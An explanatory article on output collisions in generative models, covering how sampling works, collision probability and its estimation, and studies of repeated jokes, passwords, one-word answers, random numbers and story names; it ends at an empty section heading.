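# Output collisions across users: how often a generative model gives different people the same answer, and what this shows about homogenization

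## How the same model answers many users

An output collision occurs when a generative model, a program that produces text, images or other content on request, gives the same answer to two people who asked independently. In one experiment, participants had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Nine of those who used the chatbot ChatGPT named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to *New in Nature*, a notice from the Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school. The nine had not consulted one another, but all had used the same product, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as Axios (2025) reported in *Study*.

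A collision is a pair of outputs, drawn independently for two users, that count as the same under a stated rule. The rule can require identical characters, or it can allow answers that differ in wording but agree in substance. Collisions attract attention mainly because they may be a sign of homogenization, a fall in the variety of a whole set of outputs or of what people make with them. How reliable a sign they are depends on how a model turns a request into an answer and on what two users of the same model have in common.

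### From request to answer

Before a language model receives a request, software cuts the text into chunks called tokens and replaces each with a number. Barolo (2026) writes in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside computer science, that the full list of possible tokens typically has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries. Most entries are complete words, and perhaps a third are fragments. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a manual for developers, estimates that a token averages about four characters, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 words.

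The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The technical name for this loop is "autoregressive" generation (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer, or when the answer reaches a length limit.

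One question can have many answers because the model picks each next word by a random draw. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The next word could be "right", "around" or "back". All three are plausible, so the model gives each some probability, and different users can see different endings.

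The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

In an invented example, a name has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The model produces the complete name with probability 0.324, or about one time in three. The first token is the least certain, and once it has come up, the model completes the name about 65% of the time. If an answer instead has 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, that exact text appears in only about 0.7% of draws, even though the model is close to certain at every step. Word-for-word repeats are therefore much more likely with names, passwords and one-line jokes than with essays.

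Developers can change how the draw works. Raising the temperature setting makes the tokens' probabilities more even, while lowering it favors the most likely tokens more strongly. Top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. In Google Cloud's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 leaves only the first two. Greedy decoding, which is what developers get by setting the temperature to 0, takes the most likely token at every step instead of drawing one.

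### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from the model's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. The first stage trains the model only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and the result is called a base model. A base model continues the text it receives but doesn't necessarily answer it. Given a request for a toy name, it might produce a name or nine more requests like those on a homework sheet, because documents of both kinds exist.

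Developers then train the base model further, usually in three stages. The practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sums them up as teaching form, taste and judgment.

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues the training on example requests with suitable answers, so that the model learns to reply in the manner of an assistant.
- **Preference tuning** trains the model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the main model learns to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
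- **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a problem, and a unit test or a comparison with the known solution determines the reward.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the whole training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. Their larger reasoning model took about 56 days to train. Roughly 47 of those days went into the base model, and the other nine covered SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, including repeated runs to find good settings. So the model learned most of what it knows about language before it was trained as an assistant, and a fairly short period at the end determines how it behaves towards users.

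Developers don't always follow this sequence. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version, RL-Zero, by going straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They also deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of the base model's training data to prepare it for the stages that followed. A study that uses a base model to represent behavior before those stages may therefore be using a model that already has some of the traits they are meant to produce.

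However a model is trained, the result is one set of weights, and the provider serves copies of those weights to everyone who picks that model. If a training step raises the probability of a particular toy name, it does so for all users.

### What two users share

Two people who open the same chatbot use the same model weights, provided the service gives them the same version. They usually also share a system prompt, which contains instructions that the provider places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. In a consumer app, they tend to share the temperature and other sampling settings.

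Users differ in how they word their requests, in the earlier turns of their conversations and in anything the service has stored about them. They also get different random draws. The software generates these from a number called a seed, and according to Google Cloud, each request uses a random seed by default. A developer who fixes the seed will mostly get the same response again, though Google does not guarantee it.

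Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that participants in the brainstorming study often gave ChatGPT similar prompts, and that the study's researchers think some of the convergence may come from how people used the tool. Participants in an experiment all work from the same task description, and some may paste it in as their prompt. The general public has no shared task description, so the collision rate outside the laboratory may differ from the rate in an experiment.

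Are two such outputs independent? Given the prompt and the model, yes. Write x for everything the model receives, from the system prompt to the request. For two users with the same x, the chance that one gets answer a and the other gets answer b is a plain product:

P(a and b | x, model) = P(a | x, model) × P(b | x, model)

The model samples each user's answer independently, like separate throws of a loaded die. If two users' requests differ, the samples are still independent but come from different distributions, which may overlap a lot or hardly at all.

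Different users' answers are not independent to an observer who doesn't know which model produced them. Suppose a chatbot runs one of a thousand equally likely models. Each model has a different most likely toy name, which it produces half the time; the rest of the time it produces names that never recur. Before seeing any output, the observer should put the chance that the next user gets "Build-a-Breeze Castle", one of the thousand most likely names, at 1 in 2,000. Once one user gets that name, the observer knows which model is running, and the chance that the next user gets it too rises to 1 in 2. An observer who knew the model from the start would have put the chance at 1 in 2 both before and after seeing the first user's answer.

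Lennart Meincke, who led the study, told Knowledge at Wharton that repeated sessions give fewer distinct ideas because "they all come from the same underlying distribution." (Meincke also described the model as averaging the most likely completions, but it actually draws one of them.) So agreement among users of one model is weak evidence for whatever they agree on. If nine inventors with no common source arrived at the same name, we might suspect that it suits the toy unusually well, but nine ChatGPT users who got the same name may only have learned which name ChatGPT tends to give.

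Under greedy decoding, identical prompts should give identical answers, but on real servers they often do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which Horace He gave a large open model from the Qwen family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model returned 80 different texts, the most common of them 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

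He traced the differences to how busy the server was. A server processes many requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. When the code kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also identifies the number and version of the graphics processors as causes.

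The volume of other people's traffic therefore affects a user's answer, but what they type does not. At ordinary temperatures, the deliberate randomness of sampling probably outweighs this effect, so it is still accurate enough to describe users' answers as separate draws. The Feynman texts are more useful as a warning that the number of different answers depends on how sameness is defined. Exact matching gives 80, while a reader who wanted to know about Feynman might well count one.

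### What OpenAI's terms provide

OpenAI has warned its customers about collisions for years. In clause 3(b) of its March 2023 *Terms of Use*, titled "Similarity of Content", the company warned that, because of the nature of machine learning, its services might generate "the same or similar output" for other parties. As an example, it said that a user who asked "What color is the sky?" might get the same answer, that the sky is blue, as others who asked something similar. Under the clause, responses generated for other users did not count as the user's own content.

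The current version, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, 2026, keeps the warning but drops the example about the sky. It states that "output may not be unique" and that other users may receive similar output. This wording was already in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024). Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom accept the same clause under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which apply to companies and developers, include both the newer warning and the older statement that responses generated for others are not the customer's output.

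The similarity clause limits the assignment just before it, in which OpenAI gives each user its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. The assignment does not extend to other users' output. The words "if any", which were not in the 2023 text, leave open whether there is anything to own. That is a question of copyright law, which a contract between OpenAI and a user cannot settle.

When nine people get the same toy name from OpenAI's model, OpenAI's terms give each of them whatever rights OpenAI had in the copy it generated for that person, but no rights over the other eight copies. A user who found the same name on somebody else's product could not cite the terms as proof of sole ownership, and neither could the other party. Any exclusive claim would have to come from elsewhere, such as trademark law or what the user had added to the output.

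The clause is weak evidence about homogenization. It shows that OpenAI's lawyers thought repeated answers were likely enough to provide for, but it gives no figure for how likely. It also doesn't distinguish between questions that should get the same answer, such as what colour the sky is, and requests where users have some reason to mind getting the same answer, such as a name for a new toy.

The two cases also show why it helps to separate how often outputs collide from why they collide and whether it matters. A collision rate means little without a fixed prompt, a rule for which outputs count as the same, and a comparison with what people would have produced unaided. The rate may be high because the question has one right answer, the users typed nearly the same words, the temperature was low, or training concentrated probability on a few replies. Each of these causes would call for a different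 remedy or for none. Whether the repeats do any harm depends on what people wanted the outputs for and what they do with them next, which a count of matching answers doesn't measure.

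## Collision probability and how to calculate it

Take one prompt, one model and one set of sampling settings, and let p(a) be the probability that the model produces answer a. Two users who ask independently both get a with probability p(a) × p(a). Adding up these squares over all possible answers gives the chance that the two users get the same answer, whichever it is:

C = p(a₁)² + p(a₂)² + p(a₃)² + …

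The collision probability, C, is the chance that two users who give a model the same prompt get the same answer. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. Suppose a model names a toy "Whirly" 50% of the time, "Brickfan" 30% of the time and "Gusty" 20% of the time. Then C = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so two users have a 38% chance of getting the same name. C is 1 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1/K for a model that picks evenly among K answers.

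The inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability. For the toy names it is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ecologists use the sum that gives C, which they call Simpson's index, to measure how far a few species dominate a habitat. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) applies it to language models.

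### Estimating C from a sample

Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal its full list of probabilities, so researchers usually estimate C by asking the same question many times. If they collect N answers, and distinct answer i turns up nᵢ times, the estimate is:

estimated C = sum of nᵢ(nᵢ − 1), divided by N(N − 1)

The denominator is the number of ways to pick one answer from the sample and then a second from the rest. The numerator is the number of those picks in which the two answers match. Each pick is a pair of independent draws that match with probability C, so the estimate is correct on average. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (Qiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how many ways a model might continue a text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls the same formula the "Slop Ratio" and applies it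 to characters in AI-written stories. On average across 19 models, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time.

Adding up the squares of the observed shares is simpler, but it overestimates the collision probability because it also compares each answer with itself. In a sample of 50 answers with no repeats, the squared shares add up to 0.02, which suggests an effective number of 50 even if the model has a billion equally likely answers. The formula above gives a collision probability of zero for the same sample.

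When no two answers match, C is zero and 1/C is undefined, so Qiang and colleagues record the sample size as the effective number, purely as a convention. Even when some answers match, 1/C is harder to estimate than C, because a small error in a small C changes 1/C a lot.

### Fifty passwords from Claude

For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. It used Amazon's cloud service, which leaves out the system prompt in Claude's own apps. The coding agent that wrote the test scripts set the temperature to 0.7, which Irregular did not notice at first.

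The 50 requests produced 30 distinct strings. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. Three others came up twice each, and the remaining 26 once each. The numerator is therefore 18 × 17 + 3 × (2 × 1) = 312, and the denominator is 50 × 49 = 2,450:

estimated C = 312 / 2,450 ≈ 0.127, and 1/C ≈ 8

Two people who asked in this way would get the same password about one time in eight, as if Claude were picking at random from eight equally likely passwords. Of the 312 matches, 306 come from the most common password. Its share is uncertain because there were only fifty draws, and a standard 95% interval runs from 24% to 50%. That puts the collision probability C between about 0.06 and 0.25, and the effective number of passwords between about 4 and 17.

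Password-strength checkers, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rated a password generated by Claude at around 100 bits. A 100-bit password is as hard to guess as a random pick from 2^100, or about 10^30, strings. Choosing each of 16 characters uniformly at random from 70 letters, digits and symbols would give about 98 bits. But a checker scores a single string and can't measure how often the same source produces it. On the same scale, a C of 0.127 corresponds to about 3 bits.

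The other models in the test repeated themselves much less. GPT-5.2 often offered several passwords at once, so Irregular took the first from each response. One pair out of 1,225 matched, giving a C of about 0.0008 and an effective number of about 1,200. An estimate based on one match could easily be several times too high or too low. Gemini 3 Flash produced no exact repeats, but two of its strings differed only by a dollar sign at the end. If it had been picking evenly from fewer than about 400 strings, the chance of no repeats in a sample of 50 would have been less than 5%.

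### From fifty requests to a thousand users

In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. This surprises most people because they think of 23 individuals, when what counts is the 253 pairs they form. The same goes for users of a chatbot. N users form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability C, so:

expected matching pairs = C × N(N − 1)/2

A thousand users form 499,500 pairs. At Claude's estimated C, about 63,600 of those pairs would have matching passwords. With truly random 100-bit passwords, the expected number of matching pairs would be about 4 × 10^-25. A match would become likely only with more than a quadrillion users.

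Most of the 63,600 pairs would come from a single group of about 350 people who got the most common password, while many other users would have a password that nobody else got. In Irregular's sample of 50 passwords, 26 had no duplicate.

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) and *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) derive approximations that treat the model as if it drew from 1/C equally likely answers. In the first paper's version, the chance that one draw matches at least one of N − 1 others is about 1 − e^(−(N − 1)C), assuming that no single answer is very common. For the 50 Claude passwords, this formula gives 99.8%, but the true figure was 48%. The expected number of matching pairs can be calculated without assuming that no answer is very common.

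Repeated passwords are a security problem because an attacker can ask the same model. If an attacker asks Claude for one password and tries it on the account of someone who also got their password from Claude, it works with probability C, or about 13%. If the attacker collects 50 passwords and tries the most common one, it works about 36% of the time. A limit on login attempts would not stop either attack, since each uses only one guess.

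Attackers already use dictionary attacks, in which they try lists of likely passwords. Malwarebytes' *AI-generated passwords are a security risk* (2026) notes that adding about a thousand common chatbot passwords to such a list takes almost no effort. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. Irregular got the most common password twice in ten requests at the highest temperature Claude allows.

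The number of exposed accounts is unclear. *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News report, describes a search of the code-sharing site GitHub for `K9#mP`, a common opening of Claude passwords, which returned 113 results. Most were harmless, such as placeholders and security guides, but Irregular suspected that some AI-generated passwords it found belonged to real servers.

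Irregular found that coding agents told to set up a database sometimes made up a password without being asked for one and wrote it into the configuration file. The agents often ran a standard random generator instead, but small changes in wording affected the choice. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically used a generator when asked to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) predicts that the problem will matter more as autonomous agents begin to create accounts.

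### How C differs from other measures

People often use the share of the most common (modal) answer, the number of distinct answers, or Shannon entropy in place of C. Shannon entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over the model's answers, and it measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. In each of the three invented distributions below, the modal answer has a 40% share.

| Distribution | Distinct answers | C | Effective number (1/C) | Shannon entropy |
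|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40% and 20% | 3 | 0.360 | 2.8 | 1.5 bits |
| 40%, and 60 answers at 1% each | 61 | 0.166 | 6.0 | 4.5 bits |
| 40%, and 6,000 answers at 0.01% each | 6,001 | 0.160 | 6.2 | 8.5 bits |

Two users of the first model get the same answer more than twice as often as two users of the second, even though both models have the same modal share. The difference comes from the second most common answer, which the modal share doesn't measure. C is always at least the square of the modal share and at most the modal share itself, so if the top answer has a 40% share, C is between 0.16 and 0.40.

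The last two distributions differ only in their rare answers. Increasing the number of rare answers from 60 to 6,000 nearly doubles the entropy but lowers C by less than 4%. A rare answer causes a collision only if two users both get it, and for an answer with a probability of 1% the chance of that is 1 in 10,000. C is therefore a good measure of how often users get the same answer, but a very poor measure of whether unusual ideas still turn up, because a model could lose thousands of rare answers with hardly any change in C.

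Counting distinct answers can rank two models in the wrong order. Manthorpe reports another sample of 50 Claude passwords from Irregular. It had only 23 distinct strings, compared with 30 from Opus 4.6, and the most common appeared 10 times. Yet its C was lower, at most about 0.11 given those counts. The number of distinct answers also grows with the sample, so it means little without the sample size.

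Entropy is harder to estimate. A sample of 50 can never show more than 5.6 bits, however varied the model is, and Skobelev and colleagues note that the usual estimates are too low when there are many possible answers. Irregular avoided this limit by adding up the entropy at each character position, which gave 27 bits. This method treats the characters as unrelated, but all 26 passwords that began with `G` continued with `7$kL9#m`, so an initial `G` determined the next seven characters.

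Because entropy is an average, it can also be misleading about how easy passwords are to guess. An entropy of 27 bits would suggest that finding a password takes something like 130 million guesses, even when the first guess works about a third of the time.

### When answers match only in part

Exact matching treats two passwords that differ by one character as completely different. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also define a general version of C, which replaces the yes-or-no test with a similarity score k(a, b) between 0 and 1, where identical answers must score 1. The general C is the average score of two independent answers to the same prompt. Exact matching is the special case in which all non-identical pairs score 0. Researchers estimate the general C by averaging the score over pairs of separate draws.

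The choice of score can greatly change the result. If Claude passwords count as the same when their first eight characters match, the 50 strings fall into 13 groups, C rises from 0.127 to 0.281, and the effective number drops from about 8 to 3.6.

For computer programs, Skobelev and colleagues use a graded score. They convert each program into a tree that represents its structure, leaving out comments and formatting and standardizing names. They then count the insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other, divide by the total number of nodes in both trees, and subtract the result from 1.

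With a graded score, 1/C is no longer a literal count of answers. If unrelated programs score 0.3 on average because all programs share some structure, 1/C cannot go much above 3, however many different programs the model writes. It is therefore useful mainly for comparison with another source scored the same way. Skobelev and colleagues make this comparison with the collision ratio, which is the model's C divided by the C of human answers.

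### Why long answers almost never match exactly

Two answers can match in full only if their openings match, so C for a whole answer can't be higher than C for its opening. For passwords generated by Claude, C falls from 0.315 for the first character to 0.281 for the first eight characters and 0.127 for the complete string.

C fell further in Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman test. It was 1 until the texts first diverged, 0.984 just after, and between 0.016 and 0.077 for the complete 1,000-token texts.

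Differences in wording alone can bring C close to zero. If a model always tells the same joke but picks at random between two synonyms at 30 points in the text, the chance that two users get identical texts is (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion. If two texts count as the same whenever they tell the same joke, C is 1. A low exact-match rate for stories or essays is therefore not evidence that the ideas in them vary.

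Real models often have fewer options than this at each step, but the number of possible outputs grows with each step. Qiang and colleagues sampled 1,024 continuations from each of 384 points in texts by a small Qwen model. Over six tokens, the median effective number of continuations was 1.8, but it was at least 18.9 for the top tenth of points.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the "branching factor", the effective number of choices per token. In some models tuned as assistants, it is only about 1.2 near the start of an answer. If it stayed at 1.2, there would be about six effective texts of 10 tokens and 83 million of 100 tokens. These counts are upper limits for 1/C, because the branching factor is based on Shannon entropy, which never gives a smaller count than 1/C. The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on, so the number of effective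 texts probably grows more slowly.

Skobelev and colleagues found exact matches between complete programs too rare to estimate, so they used tree similarity instead. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of repeated queries to AI services, found some exact matches among full answers, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Among pairs collected under the same conditions, Gemini had the highest share of matches (0.062%), followed by ChatGPT (0.046%) and Perplexity (0.009%). In one case, a service gave the same text 19 times. Those 19 copies form 171 matching pairs, more than half of all the exact matches for that service. The average C over many questions can therefore be tiny even when users who ask one particular question often get the same text.

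## How often short answers repeat exactly

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times in January 2023, two months after its release. They used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and opened a new conversation for each request. Some replies contained several jokes, so the total was 1,008. The same 25 jokes accounted for 917 of them. A joke about a scarecrow that won an award for being "outstanding in his field" came up 140 times, one about a tomato that turned red because it saw the salad dressing 122 times, one about a math book with too many problems 121 times, and one about atoms, which "make up everything", 119 times.

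The paper's appendix lists a count for each of the 25 jokes, which is enough to estimate the collision probability. (The listed counts add up to 920, but the difference hardly affects the result.)

estimated C = 77,148 / 1,015,056 ≈ 0.076, and 1/C ≈ 13

Although 25 jokes made up over 90% of the output, two people who asked ChatGPT for a joke that month had only about a one in 13 chance of getting the same one, because most of the 25 were fairly rare. The top four produced about four-fifths of the matching pairs.

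Here two jokes count as the same if they make the same pun. By exact matching, the 1,008 jokes included 348 different texts. Removing formatting differences and opening lines like "How about this one" left 128, many of them rewordings of one another. Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25 jokes online and noted that people, too, mostly retell jokes they have heard. They had no human comparison group, so the estimate shows how small ChatGPT's repertoire was, but not whether it was smaller than a person's.

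No one seems to have published a repeat of the count on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing is a joke-writing test in *Persona Generators* (2026), a paper on getting models to write in the voices of many different invented people. With ordinary prompting methods, the jokes still clustered around a few subjects, including atoms and skeletons, both on the 2023 list. Newer subjects included a snail that walks into a car dealership. The paper maps the jokes by similarity but doesn't give a collision rate.

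### The One-Word Census

Much better evidence on recent models comes from simpler requests. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 prompts to 105 language models from more than twenty developers. Almost all the prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received each prompt eight times, in separate conversations with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. Parikh compared the answers by exact match, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation, plurals and spelling variants. The October 2026 version of the census has 78,348 valid answers.

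In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the models' answers. Sahara was 99% of the answers for deserts, oak 95% for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables. In the median category, the most common answer accounted for 58%. Answers varied most for virtues, where the most common one, honesty, accounted for 23%.

When prompted to "Pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers, or 46%. "Apple" was second with 44, and the answers included only 122 different words. The question itself hardly explains this repetition, since no English word is a more correct answer than any other. Some agreement is expected in categories with typical members, such as oak for trees, but Parikh found the models' answers more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

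The share of "serendipity" was slightly higher among the 87 models from major developers, at 49%, so obscure or poorly made models do not explain the agreement.

Parikh checked whether the models were just picking common words, using a word-frequency list drawn from several large collections of text. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the winning answer was the most frequent word among the answers given. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it received 4 of 828 votes for vegetable. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked. The winning answers had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% they would have had if the models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

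Frequency does have some influence, since common words within a category tended to appear as answers more often. The test also measures only how often a word appears overall. "Oak" could still be the most common word in passages where someone has to name a tree, and a model that learned from those passages would favor it.

Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on a replacement. Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and mango made up 77% of the fruit answers other than apple. Two answers drawn at random from the fruits other than apple would therefore match at least 59% of the time. Asking for something unusual does not prevent repetition either, because models also name certain unusual fruits more often than others.

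### Which models conform most

To rank the models, Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, a measure of how rare it was among the other models' answers:

surprisal = −log₂ [(times other models gave the answer + 1) / (number of other models' answers + number of distinct answers)]

Suppose the other models gave 832 answers to the tree prompt, 790 of them "oak", and there were ten distinct answers in all. Another "oak" would score 0.09 bits. A tree that no other model had named would score 9.7 bits, and adding 1 to the count keeps that score from being infinite. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. One extra bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely to come from the other models.

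The table gives scores for some of the models and the average number of different answers each gave when it received the same prompt eight times.

| Model | Surprisal (bits) | Distinct answers in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | 1.61 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 1.6 |
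| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.2 |

Phi-4 had the highest score of all 105 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest. Most models near the bottom are mainstream assistants from large companies. Models near the top tend to have had less training as assistants, or were trained by hobbyists to play characters. Small differences in rank mean little because the uncertainty ranges of neighboring models overlap.

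A high score can partly reflect invalid answers. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% appeared in no other model's output, but when Parikh checked 22 of these by hand, only 15 were valid. One of the invalid answers was "barometer" as a type of weather.

Newer models conform more in some model families, but not in every one. GPT's surprisal fell from 2.06 bits with GPT-3.5 to 1.24 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen also moved towards the consensus. Claude did so until Opus 4.5, but several later releases, including Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5, moved away again. Across the six main providers, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

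The ranking barely changed when Parikh rescored everything against panels with equal numbers of models from three periods. Parikh ran this test because recent models make up much of the original panel, so they might look conformist merely because they resemble one another.

### Agreement across models and repetition within one

Oak made up 95% of the answers pooled from 105 models. Whether two users of the same chatbot get the same answer depends instead on how often that one model repeats itself. The pooled figure still sets a minimum for how often the average model does so.

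Let pₘ(a) be the probability that model m gives answer a, and let P(a) be the average of that probability over all the models, with equal weight for each. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so P(a)² is at most the average of pₘ(a)². Adding this up over all answers gives:

C of the pool ≤ average C of the individual models

For trees, the pool's C is at least 0.95², or about 0.90. Averaged across models, the chance that two users of the same model get the same tree is therefore also at least 0.90. The average is close to that minimum if every model says "oak" 95% of the time. If instead 100 models always say "oak" and the other five never do, the average is at least 0.95. For "Pick a word", the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.21.

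A low C for the pool doesn't mean that users of the same model rarely get the same answer. If each of the 105 models always named a different tree from the others, users of the same model would always collide, but the pool's C would be under 1%. In a milder case, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for cheese and "mango" for fruit in all eight runs, while the other models most often answered cheddar and apple. Its users would probably get the same cheese as one another, but a different one from most other people.

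The census also has direct evidence of repetition within a model. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while DeepSeek v3.2, which descends from the same base model, did so in only 7. Eight identical answers don't prove that a model always gives the same answer, since an answer with a probability of 92% will come up eight times in a row about half the time.

The average number of distinct answers per prompt gives a firmer estimate across all the prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 1.2, so at least 86% of pairs of runs gave the same answer, even if its answers were split as evenly as that average allows. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.6, which gives a minimum of about 63%. The actual rates may be higher for both models, because one answer is usually much more common than the others.

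### Random numbers and other arbitrary choices

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected similar data to identify models by their typical answers. He asked 165 models for things like a random number, a favorite color or a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each prompt 30 times in each language, with any optional reasoning turned off. For the median combination of model, task and language, the most common answer made up 71% of responses, which puts C between 0.50 and 0.59. Coin flips raise the overall figures somewhat, since even a fair coin has a C of 0.5, but they were only one task in ten. High repetition rates are therefore not confined to English or to requests to name a typical member of a category.

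The baseline for random numbers is a fair choice, which for numbers from 1 to 30 gives a collision probability of 1/30, or 0.033. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated how far small open models depart from this baseline. These models' weights are public, so he could add up the probabilities of the tokens that spell each number instead of estimating them from a sample.

The base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B came close to a fair choice. Its most likely number had a probability of 6%, so its C was between 0.033 and 0.060. The version tuned as an assistant chose 17 with a probability of 99.7%, which gives a C of about 0.99. The smaller Gemma 3 1B chose 15 with a probability of 99.1%. Two users of the tuned 4B model would nearly always get the same "random" number, as would two users of the 1B model, but a user of one would almost never match a user of the other.

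The tuned model was further from a fair choice in all 15 pairs Ansari could compare, although the size of the change varied a lot. In one tuned model, SmolLM2 1.7B, the most likely number had a probability of only about 7% when Ansari fixed the start of the reply. The models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models may not be any fairer, however. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), an earlier study based on repeated sampling, found large models such as GPT and Gemini at least as biased as smaller ones.

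### Names and titles in stories

Whole stories almost never match word for word, but they can share short pieces such as names and settings. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models, using five nearly identical prompts such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". Of these stories, 51.2% mentioned a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias. The name Elias was about 900 times rarer in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

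One of the four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Two users who asked it for a story would therefore get the same title at least 31% of the time, even if they phrased the request slightly differently.

Rates for character names vary widely between models. The average of 7.3% that Mozo Quesada and colleagues reported covers a range from 1.4% to 18.8%. They asked each model for about 200 stories in four languages, all based on the same five objects, given either as pictures or as a written list. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest rate and named 75 characters Elias. Qwen 3.5 9B had the lowest rate when given the pictures, but its rate was 13.5% with the written list, so a model does not have one fixed collision rate even for a single kind of task.

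### What the census cannot measure

People rarely ask chatbots to name a tree, and the instruction to answer in one word could have caused some of the agreement. Parikh therefore repeated the prompts without that instruction and took the first answer in each reply. Oak still made up 95% of the answers for trees. Names of people were less stable. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word answers, but van Gogh was the most common when models could write more. All the prompts were in English, so the most common tree might be different in another language.

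Eight runs per model are enough to identify a dominant answer but reveal little about rare ones. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 92% chance of not appearing in any of the eight runs. The census can therefore show that a model usually answers "oak", but not whether it has stopped answering "hornbeam".

The settings also differ from those of a consumer app. Parikh reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and used each model's default reasoning setting. Most of the models that allow reasoning to be turned off gave less conventional answers without it. Some providers also ignored the requested temperature.

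Finally, the census gives a little-used model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. Two answers drawn at random from its pool come from the same model only about 1% of the time. If 60% of the public used one model, at least 36% of pairs of users would share it, and that model's own collision probability would much more strongly affect how often people get the same answer. Parikh expects that weighting by use would make the pool more concentrated, because the most popular assistants are also among the most conformist.

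## Near-identical longer answers and the dispute over the baseline

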